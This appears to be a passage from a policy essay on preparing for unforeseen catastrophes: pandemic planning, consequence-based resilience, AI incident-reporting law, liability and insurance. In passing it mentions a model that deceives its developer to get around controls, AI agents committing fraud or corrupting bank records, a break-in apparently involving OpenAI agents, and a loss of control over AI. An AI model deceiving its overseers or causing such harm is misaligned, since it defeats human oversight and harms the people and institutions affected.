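Hallett recommended assessing several scenarios for each risk and giving less weight to likelihood. She also wanted assessors to consider how the country could respond, since a country that can test and trace at scale faces less risk from many different diseases. Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's Civil Contingencies Secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told the inquiry that her office lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. She preferred to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly in an emergency.

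The UK Government (2025) agreed that planners should not rely on a single worst case, and its guidance requires departments to consider several scenarios. But it kept a "plausible yet challenging" worst case as the benchmark for general capabilities and rejected a single UK-wide strategy for all such emergencies as unwieldy. Worst cases can also mislead. According to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, the former cabinet secretary Mark Sedwill testified that the government acted slowly in early 2020 because it focused on how likely the worst case was, and not enough on what was likely to happen.

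The government's most useful change may be to organise its new pandemic plans by how a disease spreads. It is starting with respiratory diseases, followed by those that spread through the mouth, blood and sex, contact, and carriers such as insects. The respiratory plan should be useful against influenza, a coronavirus or a pathogen made with an AI model's help.

### Why more scenarios are not enough

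In *Driving in the Dark* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, supports planning for a range of scenarios but argues that it will not prevent failures of prediction. He gives the example of detectors for biological attacks, which look for a short list of known pathogens, although an attacker can modify a pathogen or create a new one. Similarly, the US military designed armoured vehicles to fight the Soviet Union, then used them in Iraq and Afghanistan, where they were vulnerable to roadside bombs and hard to supply with fuel.

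Danzig's advice is to "prepare to be unprepared". He recommends adaptable equipment, factories that can switch products quickly, and purchases with shorter lifespans. He would also speed up some decisions and postpone others until more is known. For a pandemic, this might mean paying for laboratories that can develop a test for any new virus, as well as stockpiling influenza drugs. Spare capacity looks wasteful in years without a crisis, and Danzig accepts that some of his proposals would reduce efficiency.

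### Plans for shared consequences

Planners can also start from what different emergencies have in common. The House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) includes evidence from the statistician David Spiegelhalter and the science communicator Alexandra Freeman that disruptive events often have very similar knock-on consequences. A planner lists the services that people cannot do without, estimates how badly each might fail and for how long, and then arranges a substitute or a way to restore it. These examples are illustrative:

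| Consequence | Some possible causes | General preparation | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of power | A storm, a cyberattack, a faulty AI grid controller | Backup generators in hospitals | Power for people on ventilators at home |
| Hospital overload | Influenza, a biological attack | Spare beds and staff | A test for the new disease |
| Failed payments | A software bug, fraud by AI agents | Cash and offline card payments | A way to find which records an attacker changed |

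The power cut across Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is evidence for preparing for consequences whatever their cause. Hospitals switched to generators at once, while people were still speculating about a cyberattack. The Spanish government published its explanation, a surge in voltage, seven weeks later. But in Galicia three members of a family died, apparently from the fumes of a generator they were using to power a ventilator at home.

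Consequences can also spread beyond the service that failed first. The engineer Jim Hall told the Lords committee that in one set of tests, 40% of failures in the electricity system caused failures in other infrastructure. Flooding directly threatens about 15% of homes in the UK, but 60% depend on infrastructure that is at risk of flooding. Planners who consider each service separately will underestimate how many could fail together.

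COVID-19 is the clearest evidence that general capacity is not enough. The armed forces supplied logistics and staff, which are useful in almost any emergency, but this could not make up for the lack of virus tests. The House of Lords committee therefore recommended organising the national assessment around common consequences, with a shorter list of risks that need specialised plans. If that list omitted something important, the general plan would still provide some protection.

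Britain already uses planning assumptions about the scale and duration of common consequences, but officials derive them from the risks in the national assessment. A risk missing from that assessment can therefore make a general plan too small, even though the plan does not mention causes.

The invented example with routes A, B and C shows what a general plan can add. Suppose each route would kill 1,000 people if nobody was prepared. The three annual probabilities add to 7%, so the average is 70 deaths a year.

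| Measure | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|
| None | 70 |
| A safeguard that cuts the risk from A by 90% | 34 |
| The same safeguard, if half the blocked risk moves to C | 52 |
| A general plan that saves 40% of the victims on every route | 42 |
| The same general plan, if it does nothing against C | 50 |

The safeguard is better if none of the risk it blocks moves to another route, and the general plan is better if half of it does. Using both would reduce the average to about 20 if no risk moves. But a general plan does not make the event less likely, and it helps only if some of the victims can still be saved.

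### Resilience to AI

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it must become central. They favour a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI models with their developers' intentions is only one. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they also want protection that does not depend on controlling who has them.

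In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether the sender is a marketer or a fraudster. A phishing filter in the recipient's email system has more information, and it works whichever model wrote the message.

They think that people and organisations change slowly, and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. This part of their wider argument also counts against them, because building resilience requires hospitals, banks and ministries to change too. Slow adoption gives everyone more time to prepare for harms that come from organisations adopting AI, but it does not delay an attacker who uses a capable model against a hospital.

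Resilience can also decline without anyone deciding to reduce it. An ambulance service can return to human dispatchers after an AI failure only if it still employs some who know the job. The service could test whether they can manage by regularly practising without the AI system and measuring how many calls they answer and how long ambulances take to arrive. Kapoor and colleagues have launched a research organisation that plans to measure harms and propose ways to improve resilience, but they do not yet have evidence of how much such steps would reduce harm from AI.

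### Reporting incidents

Incident reporting can help governments respond to a harm they did not expect and prevent a repeat. According to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026), enforcement of the EU's AI Act began on 2 August 2026. The act defines a serious incident mainly by its results, such as a death, serious damage to property, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for the most capable models have between two and 15 days to make a first report, depending on the type of incident, with ten days for a death and five for a serious cybersecurity breach.

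California's 2025 law requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, gives them 72 hours. California's list of reportable incidents is narrower than the EU's. Most of its entries require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. One entry, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to elicit that behaviour.

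The faulty ambulance dispatcher would be easier to report in Europe, because the AI Act classes emergency dispatch and patient triage as high-risk uses. The supplier would have to report deaths linked to the system even if nobody had attacked it and it had no hidden goal. But the Digital Omnibus, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2026, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU had only gained more time.

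Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that OpenAI had to report it. OpenAI filed a report anyway. By late November, the European Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Reporting rules based on harm may miss an incident that caused little damage but revealed a serious danger.

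Reporting is also slow compared with an attack. The code's time limits start when the company becomes aware of the incident. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the break-in until 20 July, so a five-day limit would have expired on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began. A report by then could help other companies fix the same weakness, but it could not protect Hugging Face.

### Making developers pay

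A company found liable for harm pays according to the size of the loss, which gives it a reason to reduce even risks that no regulator has listed. How well this works for unlisted routes depends on the legal rule. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. This is one reason it matters that California calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Under strict liability, the company can owe damages even if it was careful.

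The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, imposes a form of strict liability for defective software, including AI. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a case is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court may presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. That should help with disputes about whether AI caused a harm. But the directive covers losses such as injuries and damaged property, so nobody could use it to claim compensation for a society's gradual loss of control over its institutions.

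Liability also has a ceiling, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If a harm has probability *p* and would cost *L*, and the company can pay at most *W*, its expected payment is:

$$p\times\min(L,W)$$

If a catastrophe would cost $5 trillion and the developer could pay at most $500 billion, the developer has a financial reason to care about only a tenth of the damage, however accurately the court measures it.

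Insurers can act before anyone is hurt, by charging more for risky systems or refusing to cover a company that does not monitor its agents. The US nuclear industry has worked this way since 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island. Total cover is now about $16 billion, far less than the worst accidents could cost.

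Insurers price a risk using a record of past losses or a model they trust. Without either, they may refuse to cover it. After an IRA bomb in London in 1992, insurers stopped covering terrorism in Britain, and the market recovered only when the government agreed to back a shared fund. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI risks from some policies. Under such an exclusion, a developer gets no discount for building a safer system.

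| Approach | What people measure | Who acts | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for shared consequences | Lost services and time to restore them | Hospitals, banks, emergency services | Minutes to days, if the capacity exists |
| Incident reporting | Deaths, damage and some security breaches | Developers, then regulators | One to 15 days after discovery for most first reports |
| Liability | Losses that a claimant can prove | Injured people and courts | Often years |
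| Insurance | Expected losses | Insurers | When they write or renew a policy |

### A payment failure and a pandemic

These approaches work best on reversible harms. Suppose an AI agent corrupts a bank's records and card payments stop. The bank notices within minutes, shoppers use cash, and engineers restore the records from a backup. The bank can compensate its customers later, and its insurer can raise the premium. The emergency work doesn't depend on knowing whether the agent was confused, badly instructed or under an attacker's control.

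A pandemic from an engineered pathogen is much harder to prepare for. Compensation cannot bring back the dead, and delays lead to many more deaths. If infections double every three days, they grow 32-fold in the 15 days that some reporting rules allow. Investigators may never learn whether the attacker relied on an AI model, a textbook or a colleague, and in that case no court could decide how much of the harm to assign to a developer. General hospital and laboratory capacity would still save lives, because the response could start before anyone had identified the attacker.

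A permanent loss of control over AI could be worse still, because it might remove the people and institutions that were supposed to respond, including regulators and insurers. Preparation for that outcome is useful only if it stops the loss of control before it becomes permanent.

Slow harms are hard to detect by counting deaths. Suppose a region normally has 100 emergency deaths a week, with random variation of about ten either way, and a faulty triage tool adds one more each week. The extra deaths would take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, to reach twice the normal variation in the total. A fault that added five deaths a week would reach that threshold in 16 weeks, after killing 80 people. Even then, the count would not show that the tool was responsible. Introducing the tool in some hospitals before others would allow a fairer comparison, if somebody plans it before every hospital has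 the tool.

### Learning from near misses

One reply to these problems is that smaller incidents usually precede a catastrophe. Nuclear engineers used near-accidents to estimate the risk of severe core damage, and METR wants developers to log cases of misbehaving agents for the same reason. To encourage such reports in aviation, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other staff since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that they report within ten days. AI companies may need a similar incentive, since a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit.

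The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a developer's system causes a limited harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. The developer would then pay for some of that risk in advance, because after a catastrophe it might not have the money and there might be no courts to make it pay.

The amounts would be hard to set. Suppose the same kind of carelessness causes 1,000 accidents for every $5 trillion catastrophe. To cover the $4.5 trillion that the developer could not pay, courts would have to add $4.5 billion in punitive damages to each award. For an accident that did $10 million of damage, that would be 450 times the actual loss. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards above nine times the loss would be constitutional. Somebody would also have to justify the figure of 1,000 by explaining how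 an accident could turn into a catastrophe, so the calculation would still depend on a threat model.

People can draw the wrong lesson from a near miss, as happened with SARS. It killed fewer than 800 people worldwide before health workers contained it, and British officials took it as a guide to how bad the next such disease would be. But SARS was containable partly because people rarely passed it on before they had symptoms, whereas people with COVID-19 often did. If officials had asked what made SARS containable, and what would happen if the next virus lacked that feature, they would have had a reason to plan for testing on a much larger scale.
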